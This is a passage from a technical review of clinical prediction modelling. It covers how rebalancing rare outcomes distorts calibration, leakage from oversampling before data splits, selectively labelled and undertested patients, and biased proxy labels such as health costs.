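Macro F1 generally fell as imbalance grew. In the emergency data, it fell most for the main diagnosis, which had many rare classes, less for the patient's destination, and was more stable when diagnoses were grouped into broader categories. In intensive care, severity predictions were somewhat less sensitive to imbalance than some of the other tasks. Among the models, TabNet declined most sharply. The foundation models had the best average ranks in the emergency data, but XGBoost did best in intensive care.

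The experiment can't show how much of the decline came from the ratio between classes, because lowering the minimum also added classes to tell apart, some with very few patients. The smaller decline for grouped diagnoses is consistent with a shortage of cases being important, since grouping gives each class more patients. But grouping also makes the task easier.

Macro F1 also falls as an outcome becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a macro F1 of 0.90 when half of the patients are sick and 0.55 when 1% are. At 1%, a test that flagged nobody would score 0.50. Some of the decline would therefore have appeared even if the models had recognised each diagnosis as well as before.

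## Does rebalancing the training data help?

When an outcome is rare, developers often make it more common in the training data. Most aim for a 1:1 ratio of patients with the outcome ("cases") to patients without it, and leave the test set unchanged.

### Six ways to deal with a rare outcome

Suppose a training set has 10,000 patients, of whom 200 (2%) have sepsis. *Random undersampling* keeps the 200 sepsis cases and a random 200 of the other 9,800 patients, which discards 96% of the data. *Random oversampling* keeps everyone and duplicates randomly chosen sepsis cases until there are 9,800, so each real case appears 49 times on average.

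*SMOTE*, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, makes up new cases instead of copying old ones. It picks a case, finds the most similar other cases (usually five), chooses one of them and places a new patient at a random point between the two. Patients 3 and 4 in the small pneumonia table, for example, both had sepsis. If the random number is 0.4, the new patient has the pulse and latest lactate

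$$(110,\ 2.9) + 0.4 \times \big[(120,\ 2.8) - (110,\ 2.9)\big] = (114,\ 2.86)$$

and gets the label "sepsis". This patient is plausible, but Andersen and colleagues warn that SMOTE can also produce impossible ones, for instance by interpolating between categories. When cases are few, even the nearest ones may be very different. The midpoint between a dangerously low and a dangerously high potassium is normal, but SMOTE would label such a patient as a case.

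*Class weights* leave the data unchanged but multiply the training penalty for each case, here by 49. For a logistic regression, this is practically the same as including 49 copies of each case.

*Direct F1 optimisation* trains the model to maximise the F1 score itself, which depends on how many patients the model flags correctly and wrongly. These counts jump whenever a patient's predicted risk crosses the decision threshold, but training a neural network requires a measure that changes smoothly. The software therefore uses an approximation, such as counting a patient with a predicted risk of 70% as 0.7 of a flagged patient.

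*Moving the threshold* means the hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is above, say, 5% instead of 50%, without changing the data or the model.

### Why a 5% risk becomes 72%

Let $q$ be the true share of patients with the outcome, and $p$ the true risk of a patient with predictors $x$. By Bayes' rule, the patient's odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{outcome})}{P(x \mid \text{no outcome})}$$

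The second factor compares how common such patients are among those with and without the outcome. Copying cases at random, or dropping other patients at random, leaves it unchanged on average. But at a ratio of 1:1 the first factor becomes 1, so a model that fits the rebalanced data learns a different risk $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $q$ is 2%, every patient's odds go up by a factor of 49. A true risk of 5% has odds of 0.053, which rise to 2.58, so the reported risk is 72%. A true risk of 0.5% becomes 20%, and one of 10% becomes 84%. A milder ratio reduces the distortion without removing it. With one case for every four other patients, the factor is about 12, and the 5% risk becomes 39%.

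Rebalancing multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC don't change, apart from the effects of having less data or repeated data. The number of flagged patients does change. A patient with a true risk of 2% now has a reported risk of 50%, so the default threshold of 50% flags everyone with a true risk above 2%. Rebalancing has the same effect on these decisions as lowering the threshold to 2%, which means accepting up to 49 false alarms for each case. Ward staff didn't choose this trade-off, though it may be sensible if a flag leads only to a cheap blood test.

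In *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, Xia and Klusowski (2026) describe rebalancing as an attempt to predict well in an imaginary population where half of the people have the outcome. They also study a way to get those predictions without rebalancing, by adjusting the output of an ordinary model.

The adjustment also works in the other direction. A hospital that knows $q$ can convert the reported risk back to the true one:

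$$p = \frac{q\,p'}{q\,p' + (1-q)(1-p')}$$

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) propose a correction of this kind in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. They tested it in simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial, using logistic regression and tree-based models. The corrected predictions were generally better calibrated than those from the rebalanced models, and the AUROC was the same.

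### Results with clinical data

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. The data covered 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. They trained one version of the model on the original data and others on data rebalanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, then tested each version on 674 women not used for training.

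The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every version. The calibration intercept was close to zero without rebalancing, but between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, a large overestimate of risk. The formula predicts −1.44. (The expected intercept is minus the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds increase.)

Rebalancing seemed to improve sensitivity. At a threshold of 50%, the original model found only 31% of the malignant tumours, with a specificity of 96%, while the rebalanced models found roughly 70 to 75%, with specificities of 74 to 78%. But lowering the original model's threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, gave similar results. If doctors referred women at a reported risk of 30% or more, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so using them was worse than referring nobody. A rebalanced model gives a woman with a true risk of only 10% an estimate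 of about 32%, so doctors would refer her at that threshold.

In simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and outcome rate, models trained on the original data always had a median AUROC at least as high as those trained on any rebalanced version. Undersampling often lowered the median AUROC, especially when there were few cases and many predictors. In one setting, undersampling left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without to fit a model with 24 predictors, and the standard logistic regression failed to converge.

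Andersen and colleagues repeated the comparison on their ten clinical datasets, which cover 605,842 patients. They asked the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the mix of training cases. The models included logistic regression, boosted trees, a random forest, a neural network and TabPFN.

The median change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 for SMOTE. Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080, which is a lot for rare outcomes. The paper also reports that median AUPRC fell by 0.1 for undersampling and oversampling, but this is probably a misprint, because most of the individual models lost about 0.01.

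Undersampling clearly improved the AUROC once, from 0.88 to 0.91, for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. But that model's Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Another comparison is hard to interpret because the "original" model for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30, close to what training at a 1:1 class ratio would produce, so its developers may already have used class weights.

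We can also use the published intercepts to check the formula on different kinds of model. All five models below had intercepts between −0.20 and 0.15 before rebalancing.

| Outcome and model | Share with outcome | Expected intercept | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
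| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Raised ketones, TabPFN | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.31 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The formula works well for logistic regression and for undersampling. It can fail badly when a flexible model learns from copied or synthetic cases. Such a model can probably fit the copies closely, which raises the predicted risk much more for patients very similar to a known case than for everyone else. Applying the formula to the oversampled model for death within 48 hours would divide the predicted odds by 21, although they were only about 2.5 times too high on average, so the corrected predictions would be far too low.

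### Why recalibration doesn't always repair the damage

*Recalibration* avoids this problem by estimating the correction from patients' outcomes instead of calculating it from $q$. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested how well it works. They simulated 18 settings with 2,000 datasets each, in which 50%, 20% or 2% of patients had the outcome. They trained each of six algorithms on the unchanged data and on data modified by undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE, or a variant of SMOTE that afterwards removes patients whose label differs from those of most of their neighbours. Two of the algorithms, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, have undersampling built in.

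Nearly all the rebalanced models overestimated risk when the outcome was uncommon. When 2% of patients had the outcome, rebalancing raised the Brier score of logistic regression from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19. The effect on discrimination depended on the algorithm. Support vector machines and random forests ranked patients better after every kind of rebalancing, while XGBoost and the two specialised algorithms ranked them worse. Discrimination changed little for logistic regression, except that undersampling worsened it.

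Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated every model with

$$\text{log-odds(corrected risk)} = \beta_0 + \text{log-odds(predicted risk)}$$

This adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds. The distortion in the formula above is also a constant on that scale, so this reverses it completely. It corrects the average prediction of any model but cannot change the calibration slope, so predictions that are too extreme stay too extreme. In their simulations with a 2% outcome rate, oversampling and SMOTE lowered the slopes. A typical training set had only about 36 cases, and a flexible model trained on each of them 49 times can easily fit their peculiarities. After recalibration, rebalancing helped in only a few combinations, mainly undersampling with support vector machines or random forests, and oversampling with random forests.

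Training on the original data did not guarantee good calibration either. At an outcome rate of 2%, models trained on it predicted the right average risk, but their calibration curves varied a lot from one simulated dataset to the next. In a separate test on 34,098 intensive care patients, every model trained on rebalanced data overestimated the risk of death, and the random forest trained on the original data ranked patients by risk most accurately.

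More flexible recalibration methods can correct more of the miscalibration. *Platt scaling* estimates a slope as well as a constant, and *isotonic regression* can fit any curve that never falls. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested both with random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets, one of them medical. The main measure was the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across groups of cases with similar predicted risk. It was 0.052 without rebalancing and 0.061 with SMOTE. Platt scaling reduced the SMOTE figure to 0.021, and isotonic regression to 0.025.

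This makes SMOTE look better than no rebalancing, but Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, and they might have improved just as much. SMOTE alone raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867. That gain disappeared after Platt scaling, when the average fell to 0.848, partly because some patients had to be set aside for recalibration.

On the most imbalanced dataset, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu argues that this was mainly because it left only about 50 training examples, and reports that a model trained on an equally small random sample had an error of 0.397. But that sample was also balanced 1:1, so the test repeated the undersampling. Liu would have needed a small sample with the original class mix to separate the effect of sample size from that of balancing.

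SMOTE may have a further disadvantage when there are many predictors. Xia and Klusowski derived upper limits on the extra error from each method. The limit for SMOTE contains a term that the limit for plain oversampling lacks:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n_{cases}}\right)^{1/d}$$

where $d$ is the number of predictors. With two predictors, four times as many cases halve this term. With ten, it takes 1,024 times as many. An upper limit doesn't show that SMOTE will actually do that badly, but the result gives a reason to prefer plain copies.

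### Where rebalancing raised F1

The best recent evidence for rebalancing comes from Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*. They predicted death from intensive care records (one death per 14 survivors), looked for sentences about drug side effects in medical case reports (one in 11), and classified bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. For every method, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on separate validation data, so a poor default threshold cannot explain the differences between methods.

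The table shows F1 scores with their spread over five runs. BERT and DINOv2 are large networks already trained on other text or images. BiLSTM is an older kind of text network.

| Data and model | Original data | Oversampling | Class weights | Direct F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, logistic regression | 0.677 | 0.617 | 0.590 | – |
| Records, random forest | 0.755 ± 0.012 | 0.764 ± 0.031 | 0.770 ± 0.006 | – |
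| Records, neural network | 0.718 ± 0.031 | 0.725 ± 0.017 | 0.705 ± 0.005 | 0.688 ± 0.023 |
| Text, BiLSTM | 0.567 ± 0.026 | 0.565 ± 0.014 | 0.551 ± 0.010 | 0.450 ± 0.082 |
| Text, BERT | 0.743 ± 0.030 | 0.780 ± 0.032 | 0.758 ± 0.024 | 0.781 ± 0.011 |
| X-rays, DenseNet | 0.750 ± 0.010 | 0.755 ± 0.014 | 0.741 ± 0.014 | 0.734 ± 0.017 |
| X-rays, DINOv2 | 0.725 ± 0.012 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.727 ± 0.023 | 0.733 ± 0.005 |

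In Chen and colleagues' experiments, undersampling lowered the F1 score of every model, as did SMOTE on the intensive care records, the only data they tried it on. Among the six models more complex than logistic regression, oversampling raised F1 in four and class weights in three, mostly by less than the spread between runs. These results are too mixed to support their conclusion that oversampling and class weights consistently improve powerful models. The most convincing gains are for BERT with direct F1 optimisation or oversampling, and for the random forest with class weights, but each task had only one test set, with 171 positive sentences in one and 226 deaths in the other.

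Methods that raised the F1 score often worsened the model's ranking of examples, measured by AUROC and AUPRC. Direct F1 optimisation lowered BERT's AUROC from 0.970 to 0.900 and its AUPRC from 0.800 to 0.737. Oversampling lowered them to 0.953 and 0.783. Chen and colleagues explain that a method can improve results at one threshold without improving the overall ranking. Class weights were an exception, raising BERT's AUPRC to 0.810 and its F1 score slightly.

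The study did not measure calibration, so it doesn't show whether any of these models would give a doctor a usable estimate of risk. The X-ray results may also be weak evidence about rare outcomes. The paper reports that one in six test images was abnormal, but a sensitivity of 64%, a specificity of 93% and a precision of 90% are only possible together if nearly half were.

### Oversampling before splitting the data

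Some much larger gains from oversampling result from an error. If developers copy cases before splitting the data, copies of the same patient end up in both the training set and the test set. The model can then recognise test patients instead of predicting their outcomes. Using SMOTE before the split causes the same leak, because a synthetic patient in the training set may lie very close to a real one in the test set. Some synthetic patients also end up in the test set.

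Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They generated 10,000 artificial patients with five meaningless predictors and labelled a random 10% of them positive. No model can predict such labels, and the AUROC was 0.49 without SMOTE and 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split. Applying SMOTE before the split raised the AUROC to 0.95.

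They suspected the same mistake in published research on preterm birth. Many studies had reported nearly perfect predictions using a public database of electrical activity in the womb, recorded in 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. Balancing these against the 262 term births by copying would give about seven copies of each preterm recording. In tenfold cross-validation, a preterm recording in the test set would then almost certainly have a copy in the training set.

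Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt the methods of 11 studies, seven of which had reported AUROCs, ranging from 0.89 to 0.99. They came close to the published results only when they oversampled the data before splitting it into training and test sets. When they correctly split the data first, the AUROCs of all 11 methods were between 0.47 and 0.62, so most were hardly better than guessing.

Correct oversampling still appeared to help a little, raising the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11 compared with no oversampling. Some of this gain may be chance, because seven of the 11 methods had an AUROC below 0.5 without oversampling, and with only 38 preterm births an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. Vandewiele and colleagues point out that average gains on 104 other imbalanced datasets were similar, at 4 to 10%.

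A similar leak may explain a case study that seems to strongly favour resampling. Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days for 7,570 urology patients, 10% of whom returned. With SMOTE at 1:1, a random forest's AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.93 and its recall from 0.08 to 0.88, but its Brier score worsened from 0.08 to 0.12. The resampled models also overestimated risk. Welvaars and colleagues argue that such a model can still be useful when a hospital only needs to separate high-risk from low-risk patients.

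The rise in recall is expected from the odds shift, and a lower threshold could have produced much of it. The rise in AUROC is harder to trust. The researchers resampled only the training set, but then seem to have calculated the scores by cross-validation within each resampled dataset. The high precision, around 0.7 even for logistic regression, is also consistent with test data in which half the patients were readmitted, rather than 10%. Undersampling, which creates no copies or synthetic patients, raised the random forest's AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.83.

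The same group also used these 7,570 patients in *Evaluating machine learning algorithms to Predict 30-day Unplanned REadmission (PURE)*, where they trained models with SMOTE and tested them on untouched data. The AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.82, and the random forest reached 0.71. The two studies prepared their data somewhat differently, but if the improvement to 0.93 were real, more of it should have appeared here too.

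### Choosing between a risk and a class

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues also found that rebalancing doesn't help logistic regression, and they advise against undersampling and SMOTE. The remaining dispute is whether oversampling or class weights can help complex models, particularly on text and images. Andersen and colleagues tested only tabular data and did not try class weights. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, a protocol for a review of the field, describes the evidence comparing resampling with alternatives as inconclusive, but cites studies suggesting that resampling is often unnecessary when the sample is large enough.

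The studies also measured different things. The critics mostly tested whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome, while Chen and colleagues tested how well a model sorts patients into two classes. A doctor needs an accurate risk to discuss surgery with a patient, but miscalibration does little harm when a program only selects sentences about side effects for a pharmacist to read, as long as the threshold suits the pharmacist's workload.

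The sensible default for a clinical risk model is therefore to train on the original data and choose the threshold based on the consequences of each type of error. For a large text or image model, oversampling or class weights are also worth trying. A fair comparison of models trained with and without these methods requires tuning the threshold for both and, if anyone will use the predicted risks, recalibrating both on a patient sample with the real outcome rate.

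Undersampling has one good use, which is to save computing time when there are millions of patients without the outcome. It doesn't have to go as far as 1:1. For a predictor with a weak effect, the standard error of the slope is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{cases}} + \frac{1}{n_{others}}}$$

With 200 cases, reducing the other patients from 9,800 to 200 makes the standard error 40% larger. Keeping 1,000 of them makes it only 8% larger, and the developer can correct the predicted risks afterwards using the odds factor for the chosen ratio.

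## What happens when untested patients are recorded as healthy?

An outcome can also look rare because patients weren't tested for it. Many diagnoses require a test, and a result exists only for patients whose doctor ordered one. Researchers call such labels *selective labels*. Developers often label untested patients "no disease". *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) explains that they usually do this because a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction who get tested.

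The assumption that untested patients are healthy is often part of the definition of sepsis. Some definitions require a blood culture, so a patient without one counts as not septic. If Mrs Diallo's doctor had not ordered a culture, such a definition would have labelled her "no sepsis" however carefully the coder worked.

### What a model learns from unequal testing

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 100 in each group (10%) have a disease. Doctors test 80 of the sick patients in group A and 60 of those in group B. If the test is always right and untested patients count as healthy, the recorded disease rate is 8% in A and 6% in B.

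A model that can distinguish the groups will learn these lower rates. It can then rank patients in the wrong order, as with the two hospitals that coded anaemia differently. A patient in group B with a true risk of 12% gets a predicted risk of 7.2%, and so ranks below a patient in group A whose true risk of 10% becomes 8%. Removing the group from the predictors may not help, because other predictors, such as address, can reveal it. If doctors then use the model to decide whom to test, they will test even fewer patients in group B, and the next dataset will miss more of that group's disease.

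A test set labelled in the same way can't reveal the error. A model that predicts an average risk of 8% in group A and 6% in group B looks perfectly calibrated, while a model that predicts the correct 10% seems to overestimate the risk by a quarter in A and by two thirds in B. Measured sensitivity is also too high, as it was with Mrs Diallo's coding error. If a model flags only the 60 tested patients with the disease in group B, its measured sensitivity is 100%, although it misses the 40 untested patients who also have the disease.

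### When performance gaps appear

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens call any difference in overall testing rates between groups *disparate censorship*. Such a difference may be justified, for example if one group is older and sicker. *Undertesting* means that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. It can occur even when the overall rates are equal, if one group is sicker and should therefore get more tests. Undertesting causes wrong labels only if some of the untested patients are sick.

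According to the paper, such labels can make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other, depending on how the groups differ.

If both groups have the same mix of predictor values, and the same values imply the same risk, undertesting creates no gap in average predicted risk because the model can't distinguish the groups. In the example above, it would predict an average risk of 7% in both. That is still too low, but measures of ranking don't detect the error.

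Gaps can appear when one group has more high-risk patients and doctors undertest that group. Suppose the high-risk group accounts for 50% of sick patients with moderate symptoms and 80% of those with severe symptoms. If doctors tested only the low-risk group, the data would show 50% of the moderate cases but only 20% of the severe ones, so a model could learn that severe symptoms are less risky. If doctors tested only the high-risk group, the data would show 50% of the moderate cases and 80% of the severe ones, and severe symptoms would correctly appear riskier.

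Simulations with ten predictors were consistent with this. The difference in AUROC between the groups grew as doctors required a higher risk before testing patients in the high-risk group. When doctors undertested the low-risk group instead, the difference never exceeded 0.01.

Gaps can also appear when the same predictor values imply different risks in the two groups. For instance, women having a heart attack may have different symptoms from men. If doctors look mainly for the symptoms typical of men, they may miss some of the women at highest risk. The paper proves that there need not be a gap if, within each group, doctors give the predictors the same relative weights as they have in determining disease risk. Doctors may still miss cases, but they are more likely to miss the less obvious ones, so the ranking of patients by risk stays the same.

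These proofs assume that the predictors fully determine who has the disease and that doctors test almost everyone above a sharp cut-off and almost nobody below it. Neither assumption is realistic, so the results are more useful for identifying risky situations than for showing that a particular model is safe.

### Testing rates in two emergency departments

In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) measured how much testing differs between Black and White adults. They used 336,824 emergency visits to a Boston hospital and 541,310 to one in Michigan. Where possible, they paired each visit by a Black patient with a visit to the same hospital by a White patient with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

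The table gives the testing rate for White patients minus the rate for Black patients, in percentage points, after matching.

| Test | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The difference for blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points before matching, so age, sex, complaint and urgency accounted for most of it. Nurses may rate the urgency of Black and White patients differently, but matching without the triage score gave similar results.

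In a University of Michigan news release, *Accounting for bias in medical data*, Smith (2024) says that testing rates were up to 4.5% higher for White patients than for comparable Black patients. The paper's main matched results are the better guide to the size of the problem, and the largest difference in them is less than half that figure.

Even a small gap in testing can affect labels. In Boston, 10.3% of matched White patients and 9.5% of matched Black patients had a blood culture. If the cultures were positive equally often in both groups, the data would show about 8% fewer infections per visit in Black patients, even if both groups were really infected equally often. By comparison, the recorded rates in the example with groups A and B differed by 25%.

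The study couldn't determine whether doctors tested Black patients too little or White patients too much. Only too little testing would create wrong labels, because an untested sick person is recorded as healthy, while a healthy person is recorded as healthy with or without a test. A separate study by Michael Ellenbogen and colleagues, which raises the same question, found less testing of Black patients among people with nonspecific diagnoses, as Gotkine (2024) reports in *Black Patients Less Likely to Receive Diagnostic Testing in Emergency Department*. Ellenbogen and colleagues, quoted by Stempniak in *White patients undergo higher rates of diagnostic imaging in the ED*, suggest that White patients may get more unnecessary tests, but also worry about missed diagnoses in Black patients.

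### Training only on tested patients

One remedy is to leave out the untested patients. This works if, among patients with the same predictor values, doctors' choice of whom to test is unrelated to who has the disease. But doctors often know things that aren't among the predictors, such as how much pain a patient is in.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that this can reverse a model's ranking. In an invented example of the argument, a model uses only electrocardiograms (ECGs). Of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, 100 have heart disease that the ECG can't detect. Of 1,000 with an abnormal ECG, 300 have heart disease. Doctors test 90% of both sick and healthy patients with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, they rely on symptoms, and test 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones.

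| ECG | Sick among tested patients | Sick among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 of 180 (50%) | 10 of 820 (1.2%) |
| Abnormal | 270 of 900 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG indicates higher risk than an abnormal one. This holds among tested patients because people with normal ECGs are tested only if they have worrying symptoms, but it is badly wrong for untested patients. Evaluating the model on tested patients alone would not reveal the error.

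Schubert and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. They trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, to predict whether a patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the AUROCs for predicting a major cardiovascular event within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance.

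The two AUROCs refer to different outcomes, and a patient can have a cardiovascular event even if doctors didn't miss a blocked artery. But the change of outcome probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Other models, trained on a Chinese dataset to detect types of heart attack that are visible on an ECG, reached AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for the same events in untested patients. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored only 0.310. Schubert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing labels that the model's predictors can reveal and evaluating the model on all the patients for whom a hospital will use it, including those doctors would not have tested.

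Treatment can also determine which patients have a label. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes this problem after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions affect whether a patient's recovery outcome is observed. Evaluating a model only on patients with observed outcomes can bias the estimate of its performance.

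### Estimating the missing labels

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, keep the untested patients but treat their true labels as unknown. Their method, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM), works as follows:

1. Train a first disease model on the tested patients only.
2. Train a second model on all patients to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, $\hat t$, from the predictors and the patient's group.
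3. Give every patient a provisional label $q$. For tested patients this is the test result, and for untested patients it is the disease model's current prediction, such as 0.4.
4. Retrain the disease model on everyone, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

In step 4, the disease model's prediction $\hat y$ has to fit both the provisional label and the label in the original data, $r$, which is 0 for all untested patients. With $L$ as the cross-entropy penalty, training minimises the sum over all patients of

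$$L(q, \hat y) + q\,L(r, \hat y\,\hat t)$$

The product $\hat y\,\hat t$ is the chance that a patient both has the disease and gets tested. When this product is high but the data contain no positive result, the second term pushes the predicted risk down. For an untested patient with a provisional risk of 40%, one update based on that patient alone lowers the risk to about 30% if the chance of a test was 90%, but only to 39% if it was 10%. The method leaves the risk almost unchanged for patients whom doctors seldom test, because the absence of a positive result is only weak evidence that they are healthy.

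The method assumes that the test is accurate and that the predictors include everything, apart from the patient's group, that affects both the disease and the decision to test. The group can influence testing, but it must not affect the risk of disease once the predictors are known. The ECG example violates these assumptions because the doctors used symptoms that were not among the model's predictors. The method also can't learn about patients whom doctors never test.

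Chang and Wiens tested DCEM on simulated data with two predictors and 20,000 training patients. In one setting, doctors tested a quarter of all patients, and tested one group twice as often as the other, although disease was half as common in that group. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657 across different disease patterns. DCEM raised the median to 0.787, and training only on tested patients raised it to 0.815. But DCEM was more reliable, because its lowest AUROC for any disease pattern was 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training only on tested patients.

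DCEM also had the smallest median *ROC gap*, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, at 0.030, compared with 0.034 for the second-best method. When doctors tested very few patients, every method left large gaps between the groups. When doctors tested many patients, training only on tested patients was enough.

The second experiment used records of 5,301 Black and White intensive care patients to predict sepsis within the next eight hours. About 90% of them had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded labels as the truth. They hid some labels by simulating doctors who tested patients according to various rules. In one setting, DCEM had a median AUROC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next-best method and 0.633 for a model trained on the full labels. Its median ROC gap was 0.105, and three of the eight other methods had smaller gaps. According to Smith, the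 model did worse than chance without the correction.

These results are encouraging, but the test set had only about 1,060 patients, and even the model trained on the full labels was weak. The simulated doctors also based their decisions only on recorded data, whereas real doctors also use information that isn't in the record. In most hospitals, nobody knows the true labels of untested patients, so developers couldn't check whether the correction had worked.

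The paper evaluated ranking but not calibration. DCEM's predicted risks probably need recalibrating, because the formula counts a positive test result in both terms but a negative one only in the first. If doctors tested everyone and 10% had the disease, the formula would give an average patient a risk of 18%.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Even a label that exists for every patient can be biased if it measures the wrong thing. A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the one they care about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The model was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted a proxy, each patient's health care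 costs in the following year.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

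The model didn't use race as a predictor, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone checking the predictions against the label, cost, would therefore have found little wrong. The problem was that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust in health care.

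They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients with the top 3% of scores from each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

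Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs almost doubled the share of Black patients selected. The study also simulated removing the disparity, by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. In that simulation, the share of Black patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which is the study's best-known figure. None of the retrained models came close to 46.5%, so the table gives a better idea of what a new label can achieve.

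The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with one that combined health and costs, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Developers may not need a large dataset to compare possible labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the less biased label in similar data using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White.

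A count of chronic conditions is a better label for health needs than costs are, but it includes only diagnosed conditions. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true difference in health at the same score was larger than 26.3%, and a model trained on this count would still underestimate their needs.

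## Do data flaws and their repairs affect patient groups unequally?

Unequal testing and labels based on cost harm patients whose illness the record understates. Missing predictor values, wrong labels and too few patients in the training data can also affect one group much more than another. Developers usually choose a repair by its average score, which may not show that it helps one group and harms another.

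### Gaps that differ between groups

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe three ways in which one group of patients can end up with different gaps from another:

- **Limited access to care.** Some patients live far from a hospital or lack good insurance. American patients also often use several providers whose records aren't linked, a problem that *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* attributes partly to social conditions.
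- **Guidelines designed for another group.** Women with heart failure may feel tired, while men are more likely to report chest pain. If chest pain triggers a test, more women go without it.
- **Doctors' expectations.** General practitioners are more likely to record the weight of underweight and overweight patients, so groups with different weights have different gaps.

The first two kinds of gap are MAR if the table records each patient's group and everything the guideline depends on. The third kind is MNAR.

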